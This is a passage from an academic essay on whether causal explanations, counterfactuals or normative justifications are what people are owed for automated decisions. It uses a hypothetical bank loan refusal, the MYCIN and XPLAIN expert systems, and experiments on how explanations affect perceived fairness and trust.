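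The data are the easiest part to deal with. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high for her income. A clerical error, a wrong formula or an outdated record might be the cause. A counterfactual explanation would reveal such a mistake only if it happened to mention the ratio of her debts to her income. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable, and would require no explanation of the model.

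The justification can omit weights and hidden units. The bank's original network and the version with the doubled first unit give every applicant the same score. If refusing Ana is right with one network, it is right with the other, so the difference between them can't be part of what makes it right. This argument works only for networks that agree on every possible applicant. Two large networks may agree on every case anyone has tested but differ on others, and an engineer deciding which to trust may have to examine their weights and hidden units.

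A justification needs the details about the factors that could change a reasonable person's view of the decision. The justification given to Ana should say that the postcode flag adds a point only for people with two or more missed payments, because otherwise she might wonder why Ben, who also lives in a flagged area, got his loan. It can leave out that a unit called "third" adds the point, because that wouldn't change anyone's view.

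This also settles whether the bank could justify refusing Ana by citing only her income and payments, which Biran and Cotton's definition left open. It could not, because under the bank's own rule those two facts give a score of 2, which means approval. They might support a stricter rule that refuses everyone with her income and payments, but the bank does not follow that rule, as her cousin's loan shows.

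The answer is different for Ana's neighbour, who earns only 1,000 euros and whom the bank would refuse even without the flag. Her income and payments are enough to justify the refusal under the bank's rule, even though the flag raised her score. If she wanted advice, she would still need to know about the flag, because an income of 2,000 euros would get her the loan only in an unflagged area. A justification can therefore leave out a cause that the decision did not depend on, even though an explanation meant to help someone plan may have to include it.

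### A short sentence and a long search

Suppose the bank replaces its network and tells the next applicant, "Your postcode played no part in this decision." This claim is short and easy to understand, but it is much harder to establish than the claim that Ana's postcode did count. The clerk can show that a factor made a difference by finding one change to it that reverses the decision, but to show that it made none, he has to rule out every way it could have.

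Clearing the flag and rerunning the network is a start, but it would have missed the flag's effect on Ana's neighbour, which shows only when her income also changes. Huang and Grote make the same point about discrimination. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but interview her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would show no effect from either. As in Baron's search for causes, the number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the number of features.

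The bank could also remove the postcode from the inputs, and then no combination of flags could affect the score. But other inputs may carry the same information. If customers usually open an account near home, their branch number is good evidence of where they live. To check for such stand-ins, the bank would have to compare the network's results with data about neighbourhoods, not just rerun one application.

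Parts of a complete listing can be useful here, even though the letter to the applicant leaves them out. In the table of the bank's original network, the weights on the postcode flag are 0, 0 and 1. If the last one were also 0, anyone could see from the table alone that the flag has no effect on any applicant. Zerilli's argument is about what people need to hear, and it does not show that an auditor should have to work without access to the model's internals.

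No check will make the bank completely certain. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explanation methods can still provide reasons that publicly justify an opaque system's outputs. He is writing about science, where researchers risk drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence even without such systems. Some uncertainty seems acceptable for the bank too, as long as it says what it tested. For example, it could tell an applicant "We found no effect of postcode in 10,000 past applications" rather than "your postcode played no part", which would overstate what it found.

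Huang and Grote say that developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it. They worry that an institution could choose explanations that hide its mistakes, and they propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The number has to be limited because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Ana could ask what would have happened if she lived in her cousin's street. A caseworker who knows the model and the law could help her choose her questions.

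Under their proposal, Ana would only need enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. This seems the right standard for someone who can ask only a few questions. But the bank should still have to check its own statements, since it can run the network as often as it likes.

### Justifying one refusal and justifying the system

Two of the four parts, the factors and the data, are about Ana. The other two, why the threshold is 3 and how often the network is wrong, are about the system, and nobody can find them out by studying her application more closely. This is why Huang and Grote could reserve the word "justification" for the use of a model as a whole, and why a justification in that sense does not give Ana everything she needs.

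Whether the use of a model is justified is a separate question from whether a particular decision is. Huang and Grote note that a model may perform equally well for different groups and still discriminate against one person. It may also harm a group unjustly without harming everyone in it. A bank could have excellent reasons for using its network instead of loan officers, yet have refused Ana because a clerk mistyped her income.

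Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that governments in particular should concentrate on the system. She lists five things that someone could justify:

- why a particular case received the decision it did
- why the decision rule is right
- why the designers chose a certain measure for the system to optimise
- how, and how well, they trained it to do so
- how the system affects society, including who gains and who loses

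Pamuk says that counterfactuals and technical transparency deal only with the particular decision and the rule. She wants officials to defend the other three in public. Their justifications "will not need all the details" about how a model works, but they must appeal to values, which the model cannot supply.

Her clearest example is the algorithm that predicted A-level grades in the United Kingdom after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, relied on information including each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One of them might have learned, correctly, from a counterfactual that a higher place in the ranking would have earned her a better grade. But she could have moved up only if a classmate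 moved down, and she would not have learned that the system favoured private schools.

The government informed the public by explaining its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People could then connect these choices with the results. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm was lawful and officials had followed the proper procedures, so checking those procedures would not have revealed what people objected to.

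The US State Department's 2025 "Catch and Revoke" policy uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk imagines telling a student that she would have kept her visa if she had avoided certain phrases. That explanation would teach other students to be careful what they post, but it would not show that the phrases indicate support for terrorism. To judge whether they do, the public would need to know how the developers defined such support, which examples they used in training, and how they weighed a wrongly revoked visa against a missed sympathiser.

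Disclosure alone may not start such a debate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published a great deal about the model it uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect, and several teams of researchers studied it. The researchers disagreed about whether the model was biased, and the public had no good way to settle the question. Pamuk thinks county officials should have explained their goals and trade-offs in a forum accessible to the affected families.

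These are cases of public power, and Pamuk's argument rests on what governments owe to citizens. A private bank does not act in Ana's name, so it may not owe the public the same account. But it made the same kind of choice when it set its threshold, because a higher one means more loans to people who would repay but also more defaults. With a threshold of 4, Ana would have got her loan with the same network weights and the same file.

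## Why a causal account does not decide whether a decision was right

The threshold of 3 is one of the 16 numbers in the complete listing of the bank's network. Anyone who has the listing knows that the threshold is 3, but not why it is 3 or whether it should be. The listing also includes the weight of 1 on the postcode flag, but it gives no reason why a bank may count a person's address against her.

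### The missing premise

Suppose the bank defends its refusal like this:

1. Ana earned 2,000 euros a month, had missed two payments and lived in a flagged postcode.
2. Together these facts gave her a score of 3, and she would have scored less if her income had been higher, her record better or her postcode unflagged.
3. Therefore, the bank was right to refuse her.

The first two statements are true, and the second is a good causal explanation, but the third doesn't follow from them. It would follow if we added the premise that a bank may refuse anyone who scores 3 or more under this formula. That premise is normative, because it concerns what the bank may do rather than what happened. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The bank's defence does the same, and a more detailed description of the network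 would not supply the missing premise.

Suppose two banks in different towns use identical networks. In the first town, the flag marks streets that flood every few years, leaving residents with repair bills they can't pay. In the second, a manager has flagged the streets where most residents belong to an ethnic minority he dislikes. The networks have the same complete listing and the same causal explanation of any applicant's score, but counting the flag may be acceptable in the first town and is plainly wrong in the second. The same listing can therefore lie behind both an acceptable decision and an unacceptable one. A listing can also change without making the grounds for a decision better or worse, as the version of the network with the doubled first unit showed.

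A wider causal account that included the floods and the manager's dislike would let a reader judge the refusals in the towns differently, but only if the reader already accepted that flood damage is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan and that dislike of a minority is not.

This argument does not assume that morality is subjective. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that many philosophers regard moral facts as objective truths that people can discover, like those of mathematics. But nobody has a "moral microscope" for observing such facts, and people who try to measure them end up measuring what the majority believes. The Moral Machine project, for example, collected people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should save. Babic and colleagues object that slavery would still be wrong if a whole population approved of it. If the bank surveyed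 its customers about using postcodes, it would learn their opinions, but somebody would still have to decide whether those opinions were right.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, an expert system for recommending antibiotics for serious infections. It reasoned with several hundred if-then rules, which its developers wrote with doctors' help. During a consultation, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran on, so its explanations were more faithful than post-hoc explanations of neural networks usually are.

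Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that soon after joining the MYCIN project in 1975, he puzzled over one of its simplest rules. The rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, a common antibiotic, to patients under seven. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. MYCIN could show a doctor that it had applied the rule, but it contained no justification for it.

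Doctors should avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently. They can usually prescribe something else. MYCIN's trace left out these causal facts and also the judgement that staining a child's teeth is bad. Adding only the biology would have explained what the drug does, but not why doctors should avoid it.

A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If only tetracycline could cure a child's life-threatening infection, the cure would be worth the stained teeth. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) notes that experts can violate a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification. Similarly, a loan officer who knew that the postcode flag stood for flood damage could ignore it for an applicant who was about to move to higher ground.

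In 1983 William Swartout described XPLAIN, a system that stored the kind of knowledge MYCIN lacked. He tested it by having it build a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. XPLAIN built the program from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and recorded which ones it used at each step. The program recommended a lower dose for patients with high calcium. This rule came from the fact that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, and the principle of giving less of a drug if the patient's condition adds to its harmful effects. XPLAIN could therefore give a reason for the lower dose as well as the rule.

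XPLAIN got its principles from people, however, and repeating a principle does not show that it is sound. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of the reasons given for a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993, Clancey called them post-hoc design rationales, which help people interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but do not prove it correct.

Most of the numbers in a trained network do not even have a design rationale. Clancey could ask a doctor why the tetracycline rule existed, but nobody at the bank chose a weight of 1 for the postcode flag. Training produced that weight from past loans, and the bank's staff can only explain why they included postcodes in the training data.

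### Intentional, causal and normative explanations

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify badly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain the decisions. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked officials how they could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh (2021) uses her question in *The Right to Explanation* to introduce an account of what institutions owe people in this position.

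Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation of an action. An *intentional* explanation gives the agent's motivating reasons. A *causal* explanation may give these too, but need not. If Aruna doesn't collect her friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is a cause but not a reason she acted on. A *normative* explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of the action. For Ana's refusal, a causal explanation would be that the flag added the third point, and a normative one would give the reasons why a bank should take addresses into account. An intentional explanation would have to be about people, such as the managers who decided to include postcodes, and what they hoped to achieve.

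People need different explanations for different purposes. Vredenburgh argues that they have a strong interest in being able to plan around an institution's rules, have a say in those rules and hold decision-makers to account. On her account, planning mainly requires causal explanations of what generally helps people repay loans or qualify for jobs, rather than of how one decision came about. Having a say and holding decision-makers to account require normative explanations, which state the rule and the main reasons for it.

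One of Vredenburgh's cases shows that a cause may mean little to someone who doesn't know the reason behind it. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All of them used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because they would not know why an employer thought the test relevant. If the employer has to say, for example, that the test predicts how staff treat customers, an applicant can ask whether that is true and whether it justifies turning away people with an illness.

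Vredenburgh thinks people often need to know only the rule behind a decision, not what moved the particular decision-maker. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, the algorithm would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and calculate that she owed money for benefits she had correctly received while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge such debts without knowing how the algorithm had processed their own files. But they did need a true description of the method, because a defence of some other, more sensible rule would have been useless to them.

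### Whether normative reasons are enough

Babic and colleagues argue that a complete causal explanation might give people grounds to trust a system, but that people don't need one if the system is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. Such a justification consists only of normative reasons. Babic and colleagues criticise LIME and SHAP because these methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but cannot do so.

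They compare the task to that of an appeal judge, who checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the written reasons are sound. The appeal judge does not ask whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, really decided out of sympathy for the police.

Babic and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. It places a patient called Tom near the bottom, and he asks why. A feature attribution would not tell him whether his place was fair. That depends on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him compared with other patients. Society may also want to rule out some factors, such as race or religion, whatever the consequences. These considerations can conflict, and Babic and colleagues doubt that people should let a machine settle such conflicts.

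They use another example to show that understanding a system isn't enough reason to trust it. In it, a simple, transparent algorithm ranks patients by legitimate medical factors, but also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, because it is unfair despite being fully transparent.

But the sports car also creates a problem for the claim that normative reasons are enough. Suppose 1,000 patients are waiting, ten of them drive red sports cars, and each patient would otherwise have a 30% chance of a kidney this year. The rule cuts the drivers' chances to 27%, so on average they receive 2.7 kidneys in total instead of 3. A review of outcomes would almost certainly miss this, and a doctor could probably write a respectable medical justification for every patient's place. Someone would have to find out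 what the algorithm relied on to discover that the cars mattered. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding a system can be enough to make people distrust it. If so, people can trust a system they shouldn't because they don't understand it.

Causes also matter to justifications that appeal to a fair procedure, which Babic and colleagues allow. They imagine a queue of 100 patients in which 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, occupy the top 50 places. Below them are 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health, with Tom in position 57. They find this hard to justify, but suggest that one could try if the order had come from a lottery. (They think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.)

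A lottery can justify Tom's place only if it actually took place. The chance that a fair draw would put all 50 white patients on top is about one in 100,000 trillion trillion, so Tom would have good reason to demand evidence that the hospital held one. He would be asking what caused his position. Similarly, "we followed our rules" can justify a decision only if following the rules produced it.

### The right outcome on a wrong basis

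Babic and colleagues mention one exception to their account of appeals. The appeal court would want to know if there were evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this an extreme case, but it is hard to see why it should be an exception if only the quality of the reasons mattered, since a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion. The bribe violated the parties' right to a judge who decided on the evidence, even if an honest judge would have reached the same verdict.

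Rules against discrimination often depend on causes in the same way:

1. A bank may not refuse anyone a loan because of her race.
2. This bank refused this applicant because of her race.
3. Therefore, the refusal was wrong.

The first premise is normative and the second is causal, and neither is enough without the other. A causal explanation alone can therefore never establish whether a decision was right, but people often need one to apply a norm. It is also easier to condemn a decision this way than to defend it, because one forbidden cause can be enough to make a decision wrong, while a decision without that cause may still be wrong for other reasons.

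Suppose that banks may not use postcodes. A more cautious bank than Ana's might rightly refuse everyone with her income and payment record. Ana still has a good complaint against her own bank, which doesn't follow that stricter rule and refused her because of her address.

The case of Ana's neighbour is harder. The bank would have refused her even without the flag, so she has no claim to the loan, but she can still object that it assessed her with a rule it had no right to use. Whether the bank gave her the right answer seems to be a separate question from whether it treated her properly.

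A defender of the view that normative reasons are enough might reply that people can catch such abuses without studying causes. An auditor could compare the reasons the bank gives different applicants to check that it applies the same standard to everyone. If the bank told Ana that her income and payments were not good enough, the auditor would notice that it had accepted the same income and payments from her cousin. This check is useful and doesn't require access to the network's weights. However, comparing two people who differ only in their postcodes itself tests whether postcodes make a difference, as the clerk's test does, but with real applicants instead of an edited file. The check also fails if no applicant matches Ana closely enough.

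People may also have a claim to due consideration, which requires whoever decides about them to take their circumstances and interests into account. Vredenburgh considers it uncontroversial that people have an interest in this, even in private institutions where they have no right to an equal say. Suppose a loan officer who wants to go home refuses Ana's neighbour without opening her file. The refusal happens to be consistent with the bank's rule, which has good reasons behind it. But the officer would have refused anyone whose file was on his desk, so her circumstances made no difference to his decision. He failed to give her due consideration, and we know this only because we know what caused his decision.

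In one way, she fares better with the network than with this officer, since its score depends on her income and payments. But the network has only three inputs, and if she missed her payments because the bank's website had broken down, none of them would record that. Rerunning the network can show which facts affect its score, but not whether the bank owes her a hearing from someone who could consider the broken website.

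### Power that people can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that how a decision came about also matters because the people who make it exercise power over others. In his view, they must normally use that power for justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. What he calls a "mere justification" shows that a decision was permissible but not how it came about, so it doesn't show whether the people who made it followed proper procedures or had the right to make it. For example, even if a wise and kind dictator made only good decisions, his subjects would still have reason to overthrow him.

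Lazar concludes that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether power over them meets the standards of procedure and authority. He calls this the publicity requirement. Power places some people above others, and the community restores some equality by setting limits on it. Lazar argues that this equality is lost if nobody can tell whether the powerful respect those limits.

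Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town whose residents agree to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up a piece of litter but cannot show that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority, although it followed the agreed procedure.

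He also wants decisions to be right for the right reasons, not by luck. A small change in the data might have reversed a correct decision, or an engineer might have chosen arbitrarily between equally accurate models that treat the same person differently. In such cases the person got the right result but could easily have got the wrong one. Judging how fragile a decision was requires knowing what would have changed it, which is causal information.

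Lazar also answers London's argument that in medicine a good track record matters more than an explanation. He replies that medicine is special because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Ana is in a worse position because the bank has no such test of its refusals and can profit from decisions that are bad for her.

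Lazar's argument applies most clearly to governments. He distinguishes acting in the community's name, as governments do, from acting on its behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law, and from acting merely with its permission. An ordinary bank probably acts merely with permission, and Lazar says the standards of proper procedure may not apply in that case. He also thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community, so the bank might satisfy him by explaining its system to public representatives and telling Ana nothing.

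He says that people who cannot tell whether they are treated as equals are not treated as equals, which seems too strong. An employer who pays everyone fairly but keeps salaries secret does seem to treat the staff as equals in pay, though they can't know it. The weaker claim that they have no assurance of fair treatment is more plausible, and it still gives them a reason to demand information about how the employer sets pay.

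### Asking a machine for its reasons

Müller favours Durán and Formanek's definition of opacity in AI, by which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. By this definition, the bank's network could be opaque even to employees who know all 16 numbers, if none of them can say why the postcode should count.

Müller distinguishes three degrees of opacity. In *shallow* opacity, the affected person doesn't know how a system reached its output, but the institution could find out. In *standard* opacity, even the experts don't know. In *deep* opacity, they could not possibly know, for instance because nobody can foresee what future methods will reveal in a set of data. Ana faces shallow opacity about the network's numbers, and the bank could end it by showing her the table. But Müller's three degrees concern what people can find out, and there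 may never have been a reason for the threshold. If nobody at the bank ever had one, neither disclosure nor better tools will produce one.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, uses this difficulty to challenge the idea of a right to explanation. In her example, a lender rejects a mortgage application and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. This is a correct causal explanation. But a long history might count because it shows that someone borrows responsibly, or merely because it is more common among wealthy people. The second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. To judge the decision, the applicant also needs to know why loan history counts.

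Taylor doubts that automated systems can meet this demand. It may be impossible to reliably identify which factors made a difference in a complex system. Like Graff, she also doubts that such systems have any reasons to give, any more than a cloud has reasons for raining. A right to such explanations would also force institutions to reveal far more than bank managers ever had to. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or supports racist policies, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

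The worry about reasons is right about the system but less convincing about the people who run it. Taylor accepts that a system might have reasons "by proxy", those of the company that uses it, but says that companies usually keep these hidden too. A company still has its reasons when it hides them, and it can disclose them. If training picked up a correlation and nobody ever asked whether it was a fair basis for lending, the applicant has learned something important, which is that the lender had no justification for using loan history. The lender should then find one or stop using it.

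Outcomes can reveal harms that no single case would show, but people often need to know what caused an outcome to interpret it. Babic and colleagues describe a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, then discover that they are refusing Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be a good one if the white patients really are sicker, but the figures reveal a serious fault if doctors are failing to recognise how ill the Black patients are. Someone has to find out which is true before judging the rule by this outcome. People can therefore judge a machine by its outcomes without asking for its reasons, but they still have to investigate causes.

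### Choices that a complete listing leaves out

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, compare explanations of models to an accident report. A driver wakes up in hospital and asks why she crashed. The report describes the forces that loosened a wheel and the molecules that broke when the car hit the barrier. This may be true, but she wants to know why the wheel came off a month after Ford had serviced the car. Gillis and Simons argue that institutions likewise have to justify their rules, and that a technical account of the rules can distract from this.

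In one hypothetical case, Facebook offers a tool that lets users change their recorded sex, location or habits and see how their News Feed changes. The tool would give users accurate counterfactuals about their feeds, but it would not explain why Facebook ranks posts by engagement, and users who enjoyed the tool might stop asking for that explanation.

Decisions like this are among the causes of what a model does, so a sufficiently broad causal explanation could include them. But a complete listing of the model contains only the numbers that training produced, so it omits what people decided before and after training.

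One such decision is what the model should predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that a healthcare system used to decide which patients should get extra help. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Its predictions were accurate, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. A perfect account of how the algorithm predicted costs would not have shown whether cost was the right thing to predict. Ana's bank had to make a similar choice, since "failing to repay" could mean paying one instalment late or never paying at all.

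The bank's network learned its weight for the postcode flag from old loans. Perhaps the bank used to charge higher interest in flagged areas, and some people there defaulted because their loans were too expensive. The network would then have learned a real correlation that the bank had helped to create. The weight in the table would be 1 whether or not this happened.

The threshold depends most obviously on values. Suppose the bank gains *g* euros when a borrower repays and loses *l* euros when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when

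(1 − *p*) · *g* > *p* · *l*, which means *p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If the bank gains 100 euros when a loan is repaid and loses 900 when the borrower defaults, it should lend only if the risk of default is below 10%. If 15% of people with Ana's score of 3 default, it should refuse her.

This calculation counts only the bank's money. Suppose the bank decides that refusing someone who would have repaid does 100 euros' worth of harm, and adds this to the gain from lending to such a person. The limit rises to 200 / 1,100, or about 18%, and Ana gets her loan. If the bank also counts 1,000 euros for the harm that a default does to the borrower, the limit falls to 200 / 2,100, or about 9.5%, and the bank refuses her again. Her 15% risk is the same in all three calculations. The bank can get that figure from repayment records, but it cannot learn from them how much weight to give to Ana's interests.

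Lazar argues that institutions must be able to trace the contributions of the people behind a system, because complex software makes it easy to hide who is responsible. This requires a causal explanation of human decisions rather than of the model, and such an explanation identifies who has to answer for those decisions. But if a manager at Ana's bank set the threshold at 3 because a competitor had done so, that would fully explain where the number came from, and the manager would still have to give a reason for using it.

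## Experiments with people who receive explanations

If the bank told Ana it had copied its threshold from a competitor, she might object, or she might be satisfied just to get an answer. Researchers usually study such reactions by asking people to imagine a decision and rate it.

In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional confidence in the process averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with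 one. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

The two explanations thus reduced the intention to appeal by almost the same amount. A general description of an AI system contains nothing about a person's own case, so this result is odd if people use explanations to judge whether a ruling was right. The researchers argue that explanations make people feel that the process is fair and, above all, that the court respects them. Respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, but a court can explain a mistaken ruling just as respectfully as a correct one.

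### Five versions of one letter

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared several kinds of explanation. Its 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant rated the fairness of three official decisions, about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application.

In the daycare case, a mother learns from a letter that the city has no place for her child in a bilingual centre. The letter has five versions. One gives no reason, and a "placebo" version says only that the city follows the applicable regulations. A third states the rule that the decision depends on the capacity of the centres she chose, their distance from her home and the starting date. The last two state the same rule and add a sentence about her case. The causal version says that her chosen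 centres have no free places, and the counterfactual version says that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. Half the participants read letters with an official's signature, and the other half read that the decision was fully automated.

This table shows how much each version raised the fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason. The figures cover all three decisions and adjust for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

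| Version of the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Rule only | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Participants preferred human decisions to automated ones with every version of the letter, but the gap shrank from about 0.5 to about 0.2 points when the letter discussed the individual case. Causal and counterfactual explanations did about equally well overall, but causal ones did better in the daycare case, perhaps because the counterfactual sounds as if the mother should have chosen differently.

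The placebo result is the most worrying. Telling the mother that the decision follows the applicable regulations gives her nothing to check, since any lawful decision does, yet it made the decision seem fairer. For university applications decided by an official, it increased perceived fairness about as much as the individual reasons did.

The experiment does not show whether people prefer causes to justifications, because no letter gave a justification, such as why distance should count or why the city has so few places. The individual versions also contained more information than the others, so their advantage could come from the amount of detail as well as the kind.

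A causal explanation and a counterfactual sometimes differ only in wording. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) studied people's preferences between the two in smart environments such as automated offices. In one scene, nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, so the two explanations gave people the same information. Similarly, "We refused you because you live in a flagged area" and "we would have approved you if you lived elsewhere" give Ana nearly the same information, since she cannot easily move.

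### Whether people ask for reasons

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people want to know why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. They think people see a system as acting for the institution behind it, and so judge it by that institution's goals and values. They define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's use, which is similar to Huang and Grote's view.

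Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sheet would give jobseekers arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them. Another would list the ethical principles the agency said it had followed. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a third sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice. The third seems the most important, since an agency can list good principles without following them.

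The position paper draws its evidence from other work, citing a 2019 project in which people helped choose the priorities of an algorithm for distributing food donations. Taking part made people more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else. They had good reason to accept them, since they knew the priorities and had a say in them.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with the help of an AI system. Twelve found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but twelve said that the rules came without any "reasoning". The participants who said this may have wanted to know why the rules were good ones, as Kolářová and Schmude would expect, or just as easily where in the model the rules came from. One participant found an explanation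 hard to trust because of "not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI".

People do respond to the content of a reason when it is plainly bad. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) compared three versions of a hiring decision made with AI: one with a discriminatory explanation, one with a justification based on the applicant's experience, and one with no explanation. About 200 people rated the decision's fairness. They rated it less fair with the discriminatory explanation than with either alternative, and the version they read accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. An explanation can therefore reduce acceptance if it reveals what was wrong with the decision. The researchers point out that real employers would not give such an explanation, for fear of prosecution.

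### Feeling that one understands

People can also be wrong about how well they understand a decision. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes decisions, or how an algorithm does the same job. Some people gave their rating straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail. Each of the three experiments had about 400 participants.

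| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical images | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

At first, people thought they understood the human much better. Having to explain the process lowered their ratings in every case, but more for the human, so most of the difference disappeared.

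Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that other humans do it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. Everyone then rated their understanding of the process before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points in the first group and only 0.48 in the second, while the message made no significant difference to ratings for the algorithm. In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist had a much smaller illusion of understanding one.

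This may partly explain why people demand less transparency from loan officers than from networks. It does not show that they are right to do so, because they understand loan officers less well than they think.

Researchers should not rely on people's own ratings to find out whether an explanation worked. In 2023 Warren and colleagues used a system that predicted whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. People who got counterfactuals trusted the system more and were more satisfied than people who got causal explanations. But both kinds of explanation helped people equally in predicting the system's decisions.

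Later results for counterfactuals are less favourable. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value and counterfactuals with an interval. Participants estimated both the true answer and the AI's prediction, so their understanding of the world could be separated from their understanding of the model. The experiment did not confirm the benefits earlier studies had found for single-value counterfactuals. In the loan experiment with the rules, counterfactuals generally lowered people's understanding of the information on the screen.

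### More detail and less scrutiny

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that nobody should accept. It predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass to practise, and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time in the data they used. Its accuracy is high because most candidates pass, and a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

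Each of the 83 participants looked at eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The information was all correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

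The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, and they trusted it more than the first group did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

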